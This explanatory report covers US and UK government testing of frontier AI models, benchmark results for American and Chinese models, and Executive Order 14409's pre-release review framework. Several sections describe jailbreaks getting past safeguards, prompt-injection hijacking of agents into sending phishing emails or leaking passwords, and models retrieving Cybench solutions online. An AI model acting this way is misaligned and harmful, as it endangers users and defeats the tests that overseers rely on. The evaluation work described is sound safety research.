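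An agency uses a procurement test to decide whether to buy or use a product. It may care about price, accuracy on office work or whether the product meets federal security rules, and a supplier that fails loses a sale. The same office can help with both kinds of test, which may be why the General Services Administration is among CAISI's partners. But the decisions are separate, as Anthropic's case shows. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to phase out the government's use of its products over six months. Anthropic was challenging the government in court when CAISI announced in May that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company.

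## What government tests have found

Outsiders can read the results of only a few government tests. On 5 May 2026, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then, CAISI and its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, appear to have published figures for five. Two covered American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and three covered Chinese models. The published share may be even smaller, at two out of more than 40, if NIST's total excludes the Chinese models. NIST was counting evaluations under its agreements with developers, and CAISI's known agreements are all with American companies.

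OpenAI and Anthropic have described some later tests in blog posts, but in too little detail for others to check the results. The results of the NSA's cyber benchmark are classified. CAISI's published reports stopped in 2026, as the section on the testers' independence and capacity describes.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The American institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December. They shared their findings with the companies before release and published them two to four weeks after. Staff gave the models questions and practical computer tasks, and compared the scores with those of models already on the market.

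Most of the differences between Sonnet and the comparison models were small. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American testers gave Sonnet 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. Sonnet averaged 57% at improving other AI models, against 48% for the best comparison model, on a scale where 100% is the most that humans had achieved. It mostly scored far below human experts on biology questions, but it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist software. Testing a model without such software can therefore underestimate what someone could do with it.

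The o1 model solved 45% of the same 40 cyber challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. It did worse on some British tests, scoring 50% on software engineering tasks against 67% for the best comparison model, perhaps partly because the version tested had trouble using software tools. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says that the testers adapted their set-up to help it, and that a better-optimised version might score higher. Experts from the NSA and three other agencies helped with the American tests.

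The clearest fault was in Sonnet's safeguards. The American testers tried jailbreaks that anyone could find online, and in most cases the model answered requests it should have refused. The British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and that a developer may have further protections outside the model.

These two evaluations are still the easiest to check. US AISI's (2024) technical report on Sonnet is more than 40 pages long and includes the instructions for the automated grader. The companies' documents can be less informative. In the o1 system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI mentioned the government evaluations but left out their results.

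### Faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems

In 2025 CAISI began to look for security flaws in finished products as well as dangerous abilities in models. It found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI wrote that, under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where that person had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but its staff then found a way around those protections. Their attack worked about half the time.

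British testers focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in the product, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of the models that monitor conversations.

Anthropic gave the American and British governments several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. The testers found that attackers could mislead the system or disguise harmful requests so that it missed them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one attack exposed such a general problem that the company redesigned the safeguards. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still using one of the resulting jailbreaks to strengthen its defences when it published its account in September 2025.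 The company does not say which discoveries were CAISI's and which were the British institute's.

### From finding a fault to a safer release

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public evidence shows only that testers found a fault and told Anthropic before release. The two institutes did not report a repair or a second test. Anthropic may have made changes, but the published results don't show whether it did.

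OpenAI also reported that it quickly fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and NIST has referred to the "concrete security improvements" in the companies' posts. Neither OpenAI nor NIST has published a retest. CAISI was attacking the released version, so the flaws were probably already in the public product. If so, the fix protected existing users but did not make the original release safer.

To show that a release became safer, testers would have to attack the repaired system at least as hard as before and find that they succeeded less often or needed more effort. They would also have to consider what else had changed, because a new model may have better safeguards but also more dangerous abilities.

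The repeated British tests of OpenAI's safeguards come closest to this standard. According to OpenAI, the British institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Developing an attack that worked across the whole system now required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker. This is good evidence that one kind of misuse became harder, though it comes from the company's summary, which includes no success rates.

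Repairs also leave models open to many new attacks. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis by CAISI and several partners, reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure.

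### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's most widely reported evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models, and the centre published the comparison on 30 September 2025. CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek, because the company publishes its models' weights and anyone can download and run them.

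The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1.

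CAISI also tested security by trying to hijack agents in a simulated environment. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

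CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, the cheaper version of GPT-5. The result does not show that American models in general were cheaper.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI was more cautious. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes the centre's warning that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and reports that it said it was not claiming any model was better than another in general. The scores below, which CAISI published that December with its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, show why it matters to distinguish test results from general superiority.

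| Percentage of tasks solved | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cyber (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
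| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 is well behind GPT-5 on the cyber tests. But it beats Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, and it beats gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with public weights, on every test here except the cyber ones. CAISI's headline comparison used the highest American score on each benchmark, whichever model it came from. That is a reasonable way to compare two countries, but it is less useful to a customer who has to choose a single model.

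### Later evaluations of Chinese models

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Its answers in Chinese were heavily censored and matched about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test, compared with 7% in English. In its first month it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period.

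In a May 2026 report, CAISI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model matched American models that were two months old.

CAISI gives each model a single score using a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different tests. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into points so that each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

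V4 Pro's results varied by subject, which the single figure does not show. It scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but solved 32% of the cyber challenges, against 46% for Opus. It also did worse relative to Opus on tests that its developer could not have trained on. V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, but they scored 44% and 60% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The gap may be wider on PortBench because V4 Pro was trained on some of the public problems, or because PortBench tests skills that it lacks.

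American models can also benefit when tests are public. When CAISI examined transcripts from the Cybench cyber test, it found that GPT-5 had gotten the solution from the internet three times and OpenAI's o3 once. Private tests reduce this problem, but outsiders then have to trust CAISI's account of the questions and the grading. CAISI did commit to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak.

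CAISI also published a cost comparison that was unwelcome for American companies. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI excluded others that were much weaker or much more expensive per unit of text.

In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was "probably" the most capable model with public weights when it was released on 16 June. Overall, it was about as capable as an American model from six months earlier, and in cyber tasks it was about as capable as one from four months earlier. The strongest American models were still far ahead. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks,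 GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek had. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, but attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model succeeded more easily against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers on compliance and detail but not correctness, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards but does not show whether the model has dangerous knowledge. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights and warned that the security and safeguard results might differ on Z.ai's own service, which it did not test.

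UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so in an average of 20.

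The testers also told K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would usually be harder. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

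Testing can do little to fix a model's faults once its developer has published the weights. CAISI pointed out in the GLM-5.2 report that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks. Z.ai could release a better version, but existing copies would not change. Testing these models is still useful for warning defenders about what attackers can now get for free.

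### DualChem

Most of the published tests concern computers, partly because a program can check whether a cyber attack worked. Chemistry is harder to grade. On 28 October 2026 the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI. The administration had recently renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using its official term for AI, "super intelligence". CAISI chose the benchmark's subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem was the first benchmark from a research partnership announced in February 2025.

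DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts wrote questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, whereas earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. Developers face similar questions in practice, because someone planning to make a chemical weapon can ask about a reaction without mentioning the purpose.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when the models identified a possible harmful use, they usually answered the question. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

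These results suggest that the models' safeguards respond poorly to ambiguous questions. They do not show how many of the answers would help someone cause harm, because much of the information may be in textbooks. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the scores more reliable but harder to verify. The company also has a commercial interest in such tests, and its head of policy said it could build similar ones in any field the government wanted. In July 2026, NIST announced a separate evaluation platform with exclusive test data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

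### Measuring uplift

The more direct way to judge the danger is to measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's performance at a task. On 24 November 2026 CAISI published draft guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and asked for comments by 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an earlier CAISI draft, covers tests that involve only the model.

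An uplift study needs people. Suppose researchers give 200 beginners a difficult but harmless laboratory planning task. They assign 100 at random to use only the internet, and the other 100 to use the internet and an AI model. In the first group 20 people succeed, and in the second 35 do. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or 1.75 times the original success rate. With groups of this size, chance alone could shift the result considerably, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. (These numbers are invented.)

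Measuring uplift requires the group without the model. If 34 people in that group had succeeded, the uplift would be one point, even if the people with the model did just as well. A benchmark has no such group. A model might answer 90% of the questions about a task correctly and provide almost no uplift, because the answers are easy to find or the difficult part is the manual work. It might also provide a lot of uplift with a mediocre score if it helps people past the one step where they usually fail.

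A test's result depends partly on what the model is compared with. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should ask how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. Those tools now include older AI models and models with public weights. A new model may help an attacker much more than a search engine does, but only slightly more than a model that anyone can download.

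RAND researchers found that, as models have improved, many tasks in biology benchmarks have stopped being useful for telling them apart. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identified a set of difficult tasks that still separate models. Recent progress has been concentrated on these tasks, which researchers also think are the most relevant to real risks.

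Uplift studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks because researchers must recruit people and watch them work, and a developer may release another model before the study ends. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who had language models with beginners who had only the internet. Those with the models did better, and on some tasks they outperformed experts, despite the models' safeguards. The study is strong evidence that models can supply expert knowledge to beginners, but participants did the tasks on a computer, so it did not test whether they could carry out the work in a laboratory.

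## Executive Order 14409 and the 30-day access period

CAISI's agreements let the government test models, but they did not settle which models most needed early testing or who else should get them before the public. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addressed both questions for hacking risks only. He ordered a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary process for developers to share the most capable models with the government. The government would also help choose the first outside organisations to use them.

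### Why the administration wanted an early look

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and warned that malicious hackers could exploit its skill at finding software flaws. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials grew increasingly worried about such models. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI chief who still advised Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the alarm, according to Axios' *Scoop* (20 May 2026). Cybersecurity had not been an early priority for Trump, who had cut the budget and staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

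A bank with early access to a model like Mythos can find and fix flaws in its own software. If attackers get the model at the same time, they can exploit those flaws while the bank is still looking for them. The order therefore covers early access for defenders as well as testing.

In early May, the White House was weighing a broader plan under which officials would formally review every new AI model ahead of its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House cyber office was separately working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The order Trump signed includes neither the review of all new models nor the Pentagon tests.

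### The signing that Trump called off

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on Thursday 21 May. The White House had shared a draft with companies late on 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Trump called off the signing roughly three hours before the ceremony was due to start, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026).

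Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the draft too. Trump said he postponed the signing because the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

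Sacks reportedly told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might one day become compulsory. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the draft, also cites another explanation from Politico, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. Others in the industry asked why the Treasury had a leading role in finding software flaws, and whether a company could still share its model with allied governments during the review. Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to sign.

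He signed twelve days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive change, a cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30. The draft that Gizmodo printed supports this, since its section on frontier models is otherwise almost identical to the final version, including the clause that rules out compulsory licensing. The draft asked for models "up to 90 days" before release, which set a maximum wait, not the minimum implied by some press reports that had described it as "at least" 90 days.

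Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with winning the shorter period and with keeping the process voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. The process was already voluntary in the unsigned draft, so he either won that point earlier or defended it. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. This is plausible, since developers often replace their best model within a few months. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, says a product cycle lasts less than 90 days.

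Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in Trump's White House, thought the concession was very small. He was surprised that Trump had signed nearly the same text after rejecting it as too regulatory, and he asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Testers can measure what the model can do and warn other agencies in that time, but they cannot fix the model. Most of the benefit would have to come from how the developer and the trusted partners used the warning.

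### Who writes the benchmark and who applies it

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave joint responsibility for the test to the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult the White House's cyber, science and technology officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The order does not name CAISI, the part of NIST that already ran the government's tests with developers.

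The group had 60 days, until 1 August, to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". It also had to decide how much cyber ability would make a model a "covered frontier model". It was to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see the result for its own model.

The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The wording does not make fully clear whether this means choosing the threshold, deciding that a particular model has passed it, or both. Most commentators take it to include decisions about particular models.

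The group also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer taking part would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access.

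A frontier model is not a "covered frontier model" if it is mediocre at hacking, even if it is one of the best general-purpose models in the world. A small model built only to attack software could be covered, since the order refers to the cyber abilities of "AI models" in general. Only the NSA director can designate a model as covered, regardless of the company's own risk rating. This applies even to OpenAI's Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk level.

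Sacks said officials had agreed that the order would apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to minor updates. He gave Anthropic's move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 as an example of a minor update. The order contains no such rule. Under a fixed threshold, an update to a covered model would normally be covered too, because it would still score above the threshold. Once most leading models had crossed the threshold, nearly every new one would need review unless the group raised it. To apply the rule Sacks described, officials would have to compare each model with earlier ones as well as with a fixed score.

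### What "up to 30 days" means

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as coming before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. If the other partners get the model before the public does, the government may have it much more than 30 days before public release.

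OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the dates would work, although it was released through an informal process before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of customers approved by the administration, and on 9 July it released the model to the public. Under the order, the access period could have begun as early as 27 May and would have ended on 26 June, when those customers received the model. The government could therefore have had access up to 43 days before the public release.

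The 13 days between the two releases would fall outside the access period, but the government did much of its work then. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that CAISI had run additional tests, that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and that the administration had approved a wide release. The order sets no time limit for this stage and does not mention government approval of it.

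OpenAI had not planned a partner stage for GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had intended to launch the model openly on 26 June but changed its plans at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The order does not make clear when the 30 days should end if a company goes straight to a public launch. Officials would presumably count back from the launch.

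The words "up to" also mean that a company could comply by offering access to a covered model for only a week. The order does not require the company to wait for the whole period or for a favourable result, and it does not specify what happens when the period ends. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, pointed out that the government has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving its views on trusted partners. The 30-day limit on access gives a company less certainty if it may have to wait several weeks for those decisions.

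Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposed a stricter timetable in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), under which a company would be free to release its model when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. She also wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of decisions, with written reasons and a right of appeal. These rules would protect companies from indefinite delay but also make the review look more like a formal permit system, which the order disclaims.

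### How the government chooses trusted partners

A trusted partner is an organisation given early access to a covered frontier model. The order's stated aims for this access are to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. His examples of operators were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

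Partners who find software flaws often need another company to fix them, so Trump also ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. If a water company used a covered model to find a flaw in a widely used control program, the clearinghouse could warn other users and help distribute a fix before the model became generally available.

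The order does not set criteria for choosing partners or specify who decides if the company and the government disagree. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organisations had approved access to advanced models, and that the government had not published the criteria. Early access can be commercially valuable, especially to a security company whose competitors do not have it. The government had already vetoed some additions to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

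The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagined the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and excluding the Democratic National Committee before an election. There is no evidence that the administration has done this, and doing so would fit poorly with the order's security purpose. But without public criteria or a public list of partners, outsiders could not easily find out if it did.

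It is also unclear whether allied governments can be partners. The British AI Security Institute has tested many American models before release. If the American government must get access before any other partner, the British testers could lose up to 30 days, which might be most of their testing time. A company could avoid this by involving them earlier, if the framework allows it.

### The August framework

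The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to an official quoted by Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A White House official confirmed this publicly on 3 August but gave no details of how the government would measure models or report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

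Staff from the White House and the companies met on 4 August to discuss the document. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework before the meeting. Both accounts can be true if the three had seen a draft but not the final version.

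The White House did not let the companies photograph or scan the final document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, so even attendees were largely relying on memory. The public knows the terms mainly through anonymous people's descriptions of a document they could not keep. These accounts agree on the main points, but the exact wording is uncertain.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, gives the fullest account. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log in detail who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

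Testing a nearly finished model reveals more about what customers will receive, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems.

The framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review, according to Axios. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. This would be a significant restriction because AI companies use their newest models to write code and do research. It would also reduce the risk that a dangerous model causes harm inside the company before release. It is unclear from the published accounts how strict the limit is or whether it covers everyone at the company.

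The reported definition differs from the one in the order, and it is unclear how officials will combine them. The table applies both definitions to four hypothetical models.

| Hypothetical model | Covered under the order? | Covered under the framework, as reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model that passes the cyber threshold | Yes | Probably |
| Equally capable model whose developer will publish the weights | Yes | No |
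| Closed model that passes the threshold a year after its rivals | Yes, unless officials have raised the threshold | Unclear, as it may no longer be state of the art |
| Leading closed model with dangerous knowledge of biology but modest cyber skills | No | Unclear, as "national security risk" has no clear definition |

The exclusion of open models pleased some companies and worried others. Developers trying to catch up with the leaders may face fewer obstacles if they publish their weights. But Nolan reports that some developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

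This leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government, which China does not care about. CAISI can still test such models after release, but by then attackers can download them too.

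In September, people familiar with the process told Axios that companies still did not know exactly whom to approach, who would review the models or how to tell which models were covered. One source summarised the definition as "you know when you're making a new frontier model". The framework also lacked a process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly. A White House official said the White House was continuing to work with the industry to implement the framework.

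*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 13 October, and listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. No covered frontier model was publicly known by then, though the NSA may have designated some in secret, or companies may have submitted models under the framework without announcing it. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, before the framework was finished, but this does not show that the NSA designated the model.

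### The case for secrecy

The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to the test itself. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that if the government published its hacking problems and their solutions, attackers could use them to evaluate and improve their own systems. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the problems. The NSA may want to include methods that it or foreign governments use in real attacks, and it could not include those in a public test.

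Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. A published score might show adversaries what American intelligence considers dangerous, and developers could aim just below that score. But companies need some idea of the threshold to plan a release. Ball noted that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training will be subject to review. He also guessed, without offering evidence, that officials were using secrecy to hide their failure to find a better threshold than the old one based on computing power.

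Export controls offer a possible compromise. For decades the government has published technical limits for encryption and computer hardware so that companies know when the rules apply, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI by publicly describing the abilities that trigger a review and keeping the detailed tests secret. She would also have the government publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

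The framework's procedures are further removed from any military secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and a White House official indirectly acknowledged this when explaining why the administration was keeping the text private. The official said that even if something is unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Officials have a reason to remove passages on some of the security arrangements, which could help someone steal a model, but that reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the criteria for choosing partners.

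Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to a rulebook that does not work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, predicted that the closed process would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. By early September, opponents had sued federal agencies over the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers the lawsuit and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

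Microsoft and Anthropic both called the order an important step. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst and colleague of Ball's, was glad that it existed and less worried that it would turn into a licensing system, but he too objected to the secrecy. He suggested that the NSA build a private test and let anyone submit a model to be scored, so that developers could learn their models' scores while the questions stayed secret.

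### The NSA as both rule-maker and judge

In October, Mingyan Liu raised a separate objection in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Liu argues that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard for a covered model and to decide whether a model meets it, and that no outside experts are in a position to catch mistakes.

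The NSA could designate a model that doesn't warrant it or miss one that does. For example, if its benchmark relies on a type of attack that one company's models do well because they trained on similar problems, the NSA might designate that company's model and miss a more dangerous one from a rival. Both companies would see only what the NSA chose to share, and neither could show that the test was at fault. Other agencies help write the benchmark, and the director must consult several officials, but those officials all work for the same administration and the order gives none of them a veto.

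To fix this, Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that do long-term research for the government. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would appoint some of them to assess the evaluation standards, but cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar arrangement for cloud services, where outside assessors check a product's security before an agency authorises its use.

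These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. Liu concedes that involving them would take extra time and resources, which could be a problem in a 30-day access period. They could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance instead of checking every model. Their contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, are a more serious weakness. The centres could probably catch technical errors but might be reluctant to challenge an important customer over a politically sensitive decision.

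Liu wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or an electricity supplier could then check whether it qualified and apply. This would be easier than reforming the benchmark, because the criteria need not reveal anything about how well a model can hack.

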